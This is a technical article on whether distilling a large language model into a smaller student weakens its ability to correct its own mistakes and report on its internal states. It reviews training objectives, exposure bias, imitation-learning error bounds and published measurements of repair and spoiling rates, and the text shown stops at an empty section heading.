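# Does distilling a language model into a smaller one remove self-correction and introspection?

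## What distillation is and what it is said to remove

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to get a small model that behaves much like a large one but costs less to run. Here both networks are language models, programs that continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a list of probabilities. A distilled student can come close to its teacher's scores on tests of mathematics or general knowledge. Some researchers suspect that it still becomes worse at catching its own mistakes or reporting what goes on inside it, and that these tests don't measure the loss. Whether the researchers are right depends a good deal on the kind of distillation and on what counts as catching a mistake.

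### How a student learns from a teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They noted that the probabilities an image classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. For example, it might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot. A smaller "student" network trained to match all these probabilities (the "soft targets") learns more from each example than one trained only on the right label. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. They then removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training data, and it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected one badly set parameter. A student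 can therefore learn something that none of its examples showed, which is a reason not to assume that distillation removes a skill like error correction.

For a language model the list runs over possible next tokens. Take the problem 17 × 24, whose answer is 408, and suppose that a solution so far reads "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58" (it should be 68). Say the teacher gives probability 0.4 to "Wait" as the next word and 0.6 to "so", while the student gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9), or about 0.31. It would be zero if the two lists agreed. Training lowers the average of this quantity over all positions in all the training texts:

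$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v}p_T(v\mid x,y_{<n})\,\log\frac{p_T(v\mid x,y_{<n})}{p_S(v\mid x,y_{<n})}\right]$$

Here *x* is the problem, *y* is the text of a solution, *y*<sub><*n*</sub> is the part of it before position *n*, and *v* ranges over the vocabulary; *p*<sub>T</sub> and *p*<sub>S</sub> are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and θ is the student's weights. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write this objective as a cross-entropy, which equals the divergence plus the teacher's entropy. The student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so minimising either quantity gives the same result. In the example, a training step raises the student's score for "Wait" and lowers its score for "so". Some methods swap the two models in the formula. This "reverse" KL mainly penalises the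 student for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, and penalises it less for leaving out some of the teacher's alternatives.

Many students are trained without the teacher's probabilities. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) described a less demanding method, in which the teacher is run over the training problems and the student is trained to predict the text it produces. The loss is −log *p*<sub>S</sub>(*y*<sub>n</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub><*n*</sub>), summed over the tokens the teacher wrote. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this kind of fine-tuning to turn ordinary models into "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer, by training them on solutions from its large model R1. Text carries less information than probabilities do. The 2016 method looks for text close to the teacher's most likely output, so a "Wait"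 with probability 0.4 would tend to be left out altogether. Sampling from the teacher at random would keep the word in about four texts out of ten.

Training on text that the teacher wrote is off-policy distillation, whether or not the student also gets the teacher's probabilities. Its known weakness is that the student first encounters its own errors in use, where one error can lead to the next. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, used the teacher's probabilities as the target at each token of that text. The formula above is the same, except that *y* now comes from *p*<sub>S</sub>. If the student writes "17 × 4 = 58", the teacher supplies a target at the point of the error. The students in the paper had between 77 million and 800 million parameters and the teacher had about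 3 billion, so this was distillation in the original sense of compression.

Self-distillation drops the larger model. In the version that Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, describe, one model plays both parts. As student it gets only the problem and writes an attempt. As teacher it gets the problem together with a reference solution *y*\*, the privileged context, and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The teacher then writes nothing. It only assigns probabilities to the next token at every point of the student's attempt, so the target in the formula becomes

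$$p_T(v\mid x,\,y^{*},\,\hat y_{<n}),$$

where ŷ is the student's text. For 17 × 24, the teacher has "408" in front of it while it grades an attempt that is heading for 398. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, put the difference well: this teacher is better informed than the student, but no stronger. Reported results vary a lot. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, tested models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found gains only under narrow conditions, with degradation or outright collapse elsewhere. Nothing shrinks in self-distillation, so whatever harm it does to self-correction comes from the training signal and cannot count as a cost of compression.

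Not all small models are distilled. Developers also train small models from scratch on ordinary text, cut weights or whole layers out of a large one (pruning), or store a large model's weights with fewer bits each (quantisation). If a 7-billion-parameter model corrects itself less than a 70-billion-parameter one, size alone may explain the difference. Models called distilled usually began as ordinary pretrained ones, so they can be compared either with the teacher or with themselves before distillation. If the student lacks an ability the teacher has, that ability may simply have failed to transfer. Showing that distillation removed an ability requires comparing the student with the same model before distillation.

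### Self-correction and introspection

Self-correction here means that a model changes its own wrong output into a right one without outside feedback, such as a compiler's error message, a search result or a hint that the answer is wrong. In the second-pass form, someone shows the model its finished answer and asks for a revision. For instance, in *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025) sample a first answer from the question, then a second from the question plus the first answer. In the mid-answer form, the model corrects itself without being asked. For example, it writes "17 × 4 = 58" and corrects it before reaching a total.

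A model may be able to revise an answer when asked but not correct itself while answering, or the reverse. A request for revision already suggests that something may be wrong, and a model that complies may make a good answer worse as readily as it fixes a bad one. To correct itself mid-answer, the model has to interrupt itself without being asked. Researchers also measure noticing errors separately from fixing them. The detection rate is how much wrong work the model flags, and the repair rate is how many wrong answers end up right.

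Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, call a mid-answer correction reactive if it follows an error that has already surfaced, and proactive if no failed check prompted it. A model that gets 398 might divide it by 17, find that the result is not a whole number, and go back, which would be a reactive correction. It would be proactive if the model questioned the 58 before any check had failed. Their theory is that a model's inner uncertainty has no effect on what follows until the model puts it into words, because each new token depends only on the tokens before it. That seems too strong to me for current architectures, in which later positions also read the internal activations computed at earlier ones. Still, writing "is that correct?" clearly gives the model something to act on in the rest of the solution.

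Words of this kind are called reconsideration markers. After a count, Kim and colleagues settled on nine: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might" and "check". "Wait" was by far the most frequent. These markers are a poor measure of self-correction, though they are easy to count. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that comes before the model's probability for its answer jumps, which can still change the course of the reasoning, from a "wait" that comes after the jump, which mostly introduces a double-check. Kim and colleagues found that, on average across four reasoning models, only 24.4% of proactive doubts were about work that was wrong. Models can also correct errors without using a marker. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in half-finished solutions, and some models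 continued with the right value without mentioning the wrong one.

Introspection, in a stricter sense than the everyday one, means a report about an internal state that the state itself causes. Suppose the model adds, "I was unsure about that 58." This would be introspection if the network gave 58 a low probability and that led to the remark. But the model could also have reread the line and redone the product, which any other model could do from the same transcript. Or it could have learned to make such remarks from thousands of training examples in which they follow a multiplication. Distillation on text makes this last explanation especially hard to rule out, because the student learns "I'm not sure" as a phrase that belongs in such places, whether or not it reflected an internal state of the teacher. A fluent self-report is therefore not evidence of introspection by itself. Better evidence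 comes from changing the internal state while keeping the visible text fixed and seeing whether the report changes. In concept injection, for example, researchers add the activation pattern for a concept and ask the model whether it notices anything.

Before 2025, the dispute was mostly about second-pass correction. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues popularised prompting a model to criticise and revise its own answer, with no extra training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues point out that some of this work used rewards computed from the answer key during revision, which is outside feedback. By 2024, Huang, Tyen, Kamoi and their respective colleagues had given reasons to doubt that models could correct themselves this way. Kim and colleagues summarise that literature as showing that models fix errors that others present to them but not the same errors in their own output. Also in 2024, Kumar and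 colleagues trained large proprietary models to correct themselves on mathematical tasks, where earlier work had relied on prompts. The question has since changed because reasoning models often reconsider mid-answer without being asked, so a failed revision prompt from 2023 is weak evidence about them.

### Three readings of the claim

The evidence behind the claim is real but mixed. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation raised the average scores of the smallest students by up to 10%, but better scores did not reliably bring the students' written reasoning closer to the teacher's. They measured closeness by overlapping word sequences, so a student that reasoned the same way in other words would score as unlike the teacher. *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*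 (2025) reports that a student failed to correct itself effectively when its training data left out examples of reflection and feedback. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied models that stayed the same size and attribute accuracy losses of up to 40% to the suppression of expressed doubt.

However, some students gained the habit of correcting themselves. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that distilled models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, when given new problems, produce sentences that are much likelier under the teacher than under the student before distillation. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Hu, Lu and colleagues) used fewer than 920 examples and judged the resulting model's reasoning more flexible, though it based this on token counts.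 *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs* (Kim and colleagues) gives more telling evidence. It counted solutions that went wrong but were then corrected, and found 44 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 731 from the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning it on R1's solutions. An AI judge sorted the solutions, and the distilled model's were far longer, which left more room for mistakes along the way. But the two models are the same size, and the distilled one produced more corrected solutions, contrary to the claim that distillation removes self-correction.

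So the general claim that distillation removes self-correction is already doubtful. The narrower claim, that some kinds of distillation remove it in some students, can still mean different things. Suppose a student is given the faulty beginning "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58" and continues to 398.

One possibility is that the student has lost the ability to correct itself. It answers 68 when asked for 17 × 4 alone, so it can do the arithmetic, but it doesn't use that arithmetic to check its own line. It doesn't reach 408 even after an inserted "Wait, is that correct?" or a plain request to check the work. If the ability is gone, the student would correct fewer of its errors than the teacher under every reasonable prompt, even on problems where their first-pass accuracy is equal.

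The student may instead have the ability but not use it, which is an elicitation failure. In that case, it writes 398 on its own but 408 when given the cue. Kim and colleagues found something like this in undistilled base models. They cut failed solutions short, inserted a brief expression of doubt that did not say where the error lay, and recovered around 15% of them. When they cut solutions near the end, continuing without the cue recovered almost none. Because they inserted cues only into failed solutions, the result does not show how many right answers the same cue would overturn. They also report that 800 training examples are enough to instil or suppress the habit of voicing doubt, and infer that the habit needs no extraordinary ability. Such quick learning is consistent with an elicitation failure but does not prove one, since the model may have learnt something new from those examples.

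The least interesting explanation is that the student has become worse at everything, including correction. In that case, it often gets 17 × 4 wrong even when that is the whole question, so checking its work will not help much. Suppose the teacher gets such products right 95% of the time and the student 80%, and both recheck every line with a fresh attempt. The student will then repair about 80% of its errors and the teacher about 95%, even though the student still checks as often as the teacher. A gap of that size would not indicate a specific loss of self-correction. If the student repaired only 20%, its weaker arithmetic could not explain the difference, and one of the other two explanations would have to.

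## What the training objective predicts

A student trained only on its teacher's text gets very little practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Suppose it is solving 17 × 24 on its own and writes "17 × 4 = 58". If the teacher's solutions always had 68 at that point, no training text continued from 58, and the training loss didn't depend on what the student would do next. This is the main theoretical reason to expect distillation to harm self-correction, but its premises hold for only some kinds of distillation.

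Researchers call the mismatch between the text a model learns from and the text it writes in use *exposure bias*. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, define it as a difference between two averages:

$$\mathrm{EB}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_S}\big[D(s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_T}\big[D(s)\big]$$

Here *s* is a problem plus a partial solution, and *D*(*s*) is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token. The first average is over partial solutions that the student writes (*d*<sub>S</sub>), and the second is over those that the teacher writes (*d*<sub>T</sub>). Off-policy distillation lowers the second average directly, but it lowers the first only to the extent that the student's text resembles the teacher's.

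### How errors add up over a long answer

The standard bound comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it for tasks such as steering a car in a video game, but distillation has the same structure: the teacher is the expert, each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. Let *T* be the number of steps and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the student departs from the expert's action, measured in states that the expert visits. If *J* is the expected total cost, then

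$$J(\text{student})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\varepsilon.$$

The reasoning is easiest to follow for an expert that always does the same thing in the same state. Until its first mistake, the student has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state that the expert visits. The chance that the first mistake falls at step *t* is therefore at most ε<sub>t</sub>, the student's error rate on the expert's states at that step. After the mistake, the student may be in a state that its training data never contained. Nothing is known about its behaviour there, so the argument assumes the worst, an extra cost of 1 at step *t* and at every later step. That makes *T* − *t* + 1 in all. Adding up over the possible times of the first mistake gives

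$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T\cdot T\varepsilon\;=\;T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of *T* comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other comes from the number of steps that the mistake can spoil. With an error rate of 0.001 per step and no recovery, a student would spend about 5 steps off the expert's path in a 100-step sequence and about 19 in a 200-step sequence.

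Ross and colleagues note that the cost does grow this way in some problems, so no tighter bound holds in general. But the bound is almost uninformative for long answers. At ε = 0.001, it exceeds *T*, the largest possible cost, once an answer is longer than 1,000 tokens, and reasoning models often write far more than that. The bound is so pessimistic because it is derived by assuming that a student stays wrong once it has gone wrong.

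### Error rate and recovery

A two-state model with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on that assumption. At each step, a language model on the right path leaves it with probability *e*, and one off the path returns with probability *r*. In the long run, departures and returns balance, so the share of steps off the path is *e*/(*e* + *r*). The table keeps *e* at 0.001 and changes only *r*.

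| Return probability *r* | Average stretch off the path | Long-run share off the path | Expected steps off the path in the first 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | endless | 100% | 368 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 50% | 284 |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 9% | 83 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 1% | 10 |

All four students make mistakes equally often while they are on the path. They could all have the same loss on flawless teacher text, because that text never leaves the path and so gives no information about *r*. A test that started them from a faulty beginning would distinguish them. Within 300 steps, a student with *r* = 0.01 has a 95% chance of getting back at least once, and one with *r* = 0.001 has a 26% chance. Real mistakes are less uniform. A slip in multiplication is easier to recover from than a wrong plan, and some departures from the teacher's wording aren't mistakes at all.

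*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also casts doubt on the quadratic bound. It analyses imitation with the logarithmic loss, which language models use, and bounds how far the student's whole trajectories differ from the expert's rather than accumulating an error rate per step. Under this analysis, for a fixed number of demonstrations, the student's shortfall relative to the expert grows only linearly with length, and querying the expert during training brings no improvement without further assumptions. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse.

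The linear result assumes that the expert is deterministic, that one network handles every step, and that the student can represent the expert exactly. A student much smaller than its teacher may well be unable to represent it exactly, and language models usually sample their tokens at random. For random experts, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable in a suitable sense. Even where the linear guarantee holds, it does so because the student rarely leaves the path (a small *e* in the two-state model), so a student could satisfy the guarantee and still be unable to recover from a mistake.

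### Why the student's own text should help

Ross and colleagues also prove a better bound for a student whose error rate ε is low in the states that it visits itself:

$$J(\text{student})\le J(\text{expert})+u\,T\varepsilon.$$

Here *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To derive the bound *uT*ε, suppose the student does the first *t* steps and the expert does the rest. Giving the student one more step adds at most *u* to the cost if the student's action differs from the expert's, and nothing if they agree. Adding up *T* such extensions gives *uT*ε. If the expert can repair any slip within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the cost grows linearly with *T*. If it cannot, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the cost can again grow with the square of *T*.

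The DAgger training method runs the student, records what the expert would have done in each state the student reached, adds these records to the data and retrains the student. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to text. It should raise *r* if the teacher can recover from an error such as "17 × 4 = 58" and the loss can transfer that correction to the student.

Reverse KL, the usual choice of loss in recent on-policy work, should strengthen a habit of doubt that the student already has much faster than it can create a new one. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that reverse KL scales the push on each token's score by the probability the student already gives that token. Suppose the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.4 and the rest to "so". If the student gives "Wait" 0.1, the upward push on its score is 0.30 under forward KL and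 0.16 under reverse KL. If the student gives it only 0.001, the pushes are 0.40 and 0.006.

### Teachers that follow the mistake

The linear bound assumes that the teacher can recover from the student's errors. A language model may not always do so, because its predictions depend on all the preceding text, including the mistakes. If a solution has given the same wrong number several times, the teacher may be most likely to give it again.

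In *Knowing When to Teach*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe a teacher that stopped correcting a student's error. The student, working in Korean, kept writing that a regular dodecagon has ten sides. At the 36th and 180th tokens, the teacher's preferred next digit would have changed the 10 to 12. At the 314th, the teacher preferred the student's wrong digit, even though it had been given a reference solution. Cho and colleagues then took problems that the student failed and the teacher solved from scratch, and had the teacher finish the student's attempts from various points. The longer the faulty beginning, the less often the teacher reached the right answer. The problems' difficulty alone can't explain the decline, because the teacher could solve them all unaided.

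Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They cut solutions by Qwen3 models at different lengths and had the teacher complete them. The teacher's accuracy fell as the cut moved later in solutions that had ended wrong, but held steady or improved in those that had ended right, so length alone doesn't seem to cause the drop. Both studies used self-distillation with a reference solution as privileged context. They show that a teacher can become less accurate even with that information, but they provide little evidence about how far into a wrong solution a much larger teacher would stay accurate.

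Evidence with larger teachers is less direct. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used teachers of 32 and 120 billion parameters with a 4-billion-parameter student, and describes a "reversed exposure bias", in which the student's text is unfamiliar to the teacher. The teacher gave the student's tokens lower probability than the student did, but this must be true on average for any two models that differ, because the student chose those tokens according to its own probabilities. The teacher's predictions on student text also diverged further from its predictions on its own text as the texts got longer, but two texts that started from the same problem would tend to drift apart even if both were correct. Neither measurement shows that the larger teachers failed to correct mistakes.

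Armandpour and colleagues found evidence that points the other way. Using students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, they sampled many continuations after each of several possible next tokens to estimate how each token affected the chance of a right answer. They then compared the update that would most improve that chance with the update that distillation would make. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average agreement was 0.001 to 0.012 on solutions that ended right and 0.028 to 0.058 on solutions that ended wrong. The teachers, which were either larger models or the student itself with extra context, gave better guidance on failing solutions, though agreement was slight everywhere. This is still compatible with teachers whose guidance gets worse late in a faulty solution, because the averages also include the earlier part of each solution. Most of the tests used short reading and general-knowledge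 questions.

If teachers do follow a student's mistakes, training on the problems the student finds hardest could backfire. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correcting or Continuing?* with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher that saw no reference solution in the main runs. Out of 8,000 problems, they kept the 1,034 that the student solved at most three times in four, and trained on 904 of them. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell in all eight configurations they counted (*p* = 0.0078), even as the student's divergence from the teacher on the training text kept shrinking. The same training code raised a weaker student's score on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%.

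The direction of this result is suggestive, but the *p*-value overstates the evidence. One of the eight configurations had no teacher, and in another the student imitated the reference solutions directly. The five matched configurations alone give *p* = 0.063, and they share a student and a training set. The main test had only 30 problems, on which the original student scored 46.7% once and 40.0% twice. Three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points. Yang and colleagues also measured only final answers, so the student may have made more mistakes, repaired fewer of them, or both.

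### Does on-policy training win in practice?

Training on fresh student text does not beat the alternatives as reliably as it should if exposure bias were the main obstacle. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution per problem from the student before training and reused these solutions throughout, with the same loss as on-policy distillation. They compared the two methods on 17 pairs of models, mostly with larger teachers, and the fixed solutions gave better final accuracy in 14. The advantage tended to be larger when the two models' most likely next tokens overlapped less at the start (correlation −0.73). For a 4-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher, the scores were 57.4% with fixed solutions and 44.9% with fresh ones. Much of that gap came from letting the fresh solutions run to 16,000 tokens. With both methods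 capped at 4,000, the gap was 4.2 points.

This is stronger evidence against the need for up-to-date student text than against the need for any student text. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the fixed student solutions with teacher solutions, accuracy dropped in both pairs they tried. They also cite earlier findings that students in on-policy training can get stuck in loops of self-correction and run out of tokens before answering. These students do self-correct, but it doesn't help them.

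Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, defend ordinary off-policy training. They tuned each method separately and trained off-policy students only on successful teacher solutions. Across four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on-policy and off-policy students recovered nearly the same share of their teachers' gains. For the largest model, the on-policy runs took 14.8 and 23.1 times as many GPU-hours in the two settings, not counting the compute used to generate the teacher's solutions. Teacher and student were the same size, so these experiments did not test compression. But Xie and colleagues also reran four published comparisons, three of them with a larger teacher. On-policy training's published lead of 5.5 to 34.3 points shrank to 0.1 to 2.8 points when the off-policy students had better data and tuning.

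With 8-billion-parameter teachers and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, off-policy training on text even recovered more of the teachers' gains than on-policy training did, with 92.5% and 99.3% in the two settings against 77.4% and 73.3%. However, the student's scores on tasks outside the training domains fell by 9.2 and 14.8 points after off-policy training, compared with 2.3 and 3.3 after on-policy training. Testing only the trained tasks would not have revealed this damage, and could also miss damage to self-correction.

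Training can reduce exposure bias even without text written by the student. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma*, Wang and colleagues trained smaller students on a mixture of the teacher's sampled tokens and its full probabilities. These students matched the teacher less well on the teacher's text, but the reduction in exposure bias more than made up for this. In tests on seven pairs of models, their methods outperformed on-policy baselines with 9.7 times less training compute. They argue that this works because some steps need one exact token, such as a plus sign in a derivation, and training on the sampled token keeps the student from choosing a different one. That would lower *e* without changing *r*.

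None of these comparisons measured the error rate *e* and the recovery rate *r* separately, and they can't be inferred from final accuracy alone. In the two-state model, a student with *e* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.01 spends 9% of its time off the path in the long run. A student with both rates ten times lower spends the same share of its time off the path. Off-policy training could therefore match on-policy accuracy by producing a student that errs less often but is also less likely to recover.

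### What the teacher's text contains

The argument that distillation removes self-correction depends on the teacher's text being free of mistakes, as worked solutions in a textbook are. Reasoning models often write long solutions that contain mistakes, doubts and corrections, and a student that learns to predict them gets practice at what to do after a mistake. This would explain why DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, trained on R1's text, produced many more corrected solutions than a mathematics model of the same size. Keeping only solutions with right final answers, as Xie and colleagues did, need not remove this practice, because it mostly discards mistakes that the teacher failed to correct and keeps those that it corrected. Cutting out detours to shorten solutions would remove the practice. Giving the teacher the answer in advance may also remove it, because the teacher then has little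 reason to express doubt.

The teacher's mistakes are an imperfect substitute for the student's own. A strong teacher may never write 17 × 4 = 58, so its text could teach the student to recover from subtle planning errors but not from the crude slips that a small student actually makes. However, the student has usually been trained on a great deal of ordinary text that includes corrections, and distillation on clean solutions doesn't directly penalise what it would do after a mistake. The quadratic bound assumes the worst possible behaviour after a mistake because the training data don't determine that behaviour. A real student's behaviour depends on what it learned in earlier training and how much distillation changes it.

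The risk of losing self-correction should be greatest in off-policy distillation on short, clean solutions from a much stronger teacher. It should be smaller when the training text includes the student's own errors, or similar ones, followed by good corrections. Nothing in the objective means that distillation must remove self-correction.

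## Tests on existing models with natural and inserted errors

Tests of distilled models usually report only final accuracy, and that number can stay the same while self-correction gets much worse. Suppose a model answers a set of problems and then revises each answer once. Its final accuracy is

$$A=a(1-s)+(1-a)r.$$

Here *a* is first-pass accuracy, the share of problems that the model gets right before revising. The spoiling rate *s* is the share of right first answers that revision makes wrong, and *r* is now the repair rate, the share of wrong ones that it puts right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, prove the identity, using other names for the two rates. With *s* = 0.02, three students might come out like this:

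| First-pass accuracy *a* | Repair rate *r* | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired | Final accuracy *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.588 | 0.120 | 0.708 |
| 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.686 | 0.021 | 0.707 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.588 | 0.020 | 0.608 |

If distillation turned a model like the one in the top row into one like the one in the middle row, its benchmark score would barely change, because better first answers would make up for a repair rate that had fallen by more than a factor of four. In the bottom row, the lower repair rate visibly affects the score only because first-pass accuracy hasn't changed.

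Repeated revision would make the difference clearer. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the identity in each round and treats both rates as constant. On that assumption, the top student would reach 83% after three rounds and the middle one 72%. Their accuracy would eventually level off at *r*/(*r* + *s*), which is 94% for the top student and 78% for the middle one. The paper reports that the rates held steady in its tests, though one might expect the early rounds to fix the easiest errors and leave the harder ones.

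The gain in accuracy from revising is also a poor measure of how well a model repairs its errors, because it depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If *a* is the initial accuracy, *r* the share of wrong answers repaired and *s* the share of right answers spoiled, revision helps only when (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *as*. An accurate model has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to spoil. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo repaired 23.9% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 3.2% of its right ones, yet its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. It would have had to repair about 47% of its wrong answers to keep its accuracy from falling. Llama 3 8B started at 71.0% and gained seven percentage points, even though it spoiled 8.3% of its right answers, because it repaired 44.9% of its many wrong ones.

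Both rates also depend on the prompt. The figures above come from a prompt that only repeated the question. When Llama 3 8B was urged to look for errors, its repair rate on GSM8K rose to 47.9%, but its spoiling rate rose to 22.3%. By the identity, its final accuracy would be about 69%, lower than its initial accuracy. Encouraging the model to be confident lowered the two rates to 32.9% and 6.5%, for a final accuracy of about 76%. So a student that repairs less than its teacher may just be more reluctant to change its answers. A lower repair rate at one or more matched spoiling rates is better evidence of a lost ability.

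Comparing a distilled model with another model of the same size is also difficult because model families differ widely in how often they repair their errors. On GSM8K, Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters repaired 44.9% and 48.1% of their errors. DeepSeek's chat models of 7 and 67 billion repaired 5.6% and 3.7%, and Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 72 billion repaired 14.5% and 7.5%. Size made little difference compared with family. On yes/no questions, the larger model repaired more errors in all three families, but any change to a wrong yes/no answer corrects it, so the rate mostly measures how readily a model changes its answers.

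All of this assumes a visible first answer. A reasoning model that corrects itself mid-answer gives only one final answer, so *a*, *s* and *r* can't be calculated from its score. To study correction directly, researchers either collect a model's mistakes and ask it to revise them, or insert a mistake and see what the model does next.

### Errors that models make themselves

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three models of different strength on 500 of the more complex problems in GSM8K and collected their wrong answers, 346 in total. Li then showed each model its own wrong solutions. In one test, Li asked the model whether the solution contained an error, and in another, Li asked it to check and correct the solution. A third test allowed up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

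| Model | First-pass accuracy | Errors | Detection rate | Repair rate (95% interval) | Repaired within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% (6–35%) | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% (20–34%) | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% (22–37%) | 60.8% |

The most accurate model had the lowest repair rate. Li explains this with the *error-depth hypothesis*, that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. A strong model rarely makes arithmetic mistakes, so most of its remaining errors come from misreading the problem or choosing a wrong plan, and reviewing the same solution seldom fixes those. A weak model makes many arithmetic mistakes that reviewing does fix. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's.

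If the hypothesis is right, comparing a student and a teacher on their own errors favours the student. Suppose both repair 40% of their slips and 10% of their planning errors. If slips make up 60% of the student's errors and 20% of the teacher's, the student repairs 28% of its errors and the teacher 16%, although they check their work equally well. A student that had lost some of its ability to check could still repair a larger share of its errors than the teacher.

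The evidence for the hypothesis is thin, though. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, three more repairs would have put it level with GPT-3.5, and the intervals overlap widely. Each model classified its own errors, including Haiku, which recognised only a tenth of its wrong solutions as wrong. Haiku also reported a smaller share of calculation mistakes than GPT-3.5 (37%) but repaired slightly more errors, contrary to the hypothesis. The three models come from three companies, so differences between model families could explain the whole pattern.

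The detection rates are even harder to interpret, because Li tested only wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would have a detection rate of 100%. Without a false-alarm rate, the gap between 81.5% and 10.1% may show only that GPT-3.5 says "incorrect" more readily than Haiku. The repair rates also leave out right answers that a model might change to wrong ones. GPT-3.5 repaired 45 answers, so it would have lost the whole gain if it had changed 45 of its 332 right answers (just under 14%) to wrong ones. DeepSeek would have lost its gain by doing the same to 5 of its 470.

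Haiku repaired almost three times as many errors as it detected. Li suggests that some models fix errors by accident when they solve the problem again, and the three-round results fit this. If each round independently repaired the remaining errors at the model's one-round rate, three rounds would repair 61% of GPT-3.5's errors and 64% of Haiku's, close to the 68% and 61% that Li observed. They would also repair 42% of DeepSeek's errors, but DeepSeek repaired only 20%. The persistence of DeepSeek's errors is perhaps better evidence for deep errors than the one-round rates are, but it comes from only 30 problems.

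Models also make mistakes on the way to right answers. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compared a base model with a distilled one by auditing the individual steps they wrote for medical questions. On the 784 questions that both answered correctly, 22.1% of the base model's steps and 37.5% of the distilled model's were wrong, excluding steps with an uncertain verdict. On the 207 that both got wrong, the figures were 49.4% and 74.8%. When the distilled model answered correctly, it may have recovered from more errors, or the wrong steps may not have affected which of the listed options it chose. The counts don't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that filtering for right answers would not remove the extra errors.

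### The same error in two places

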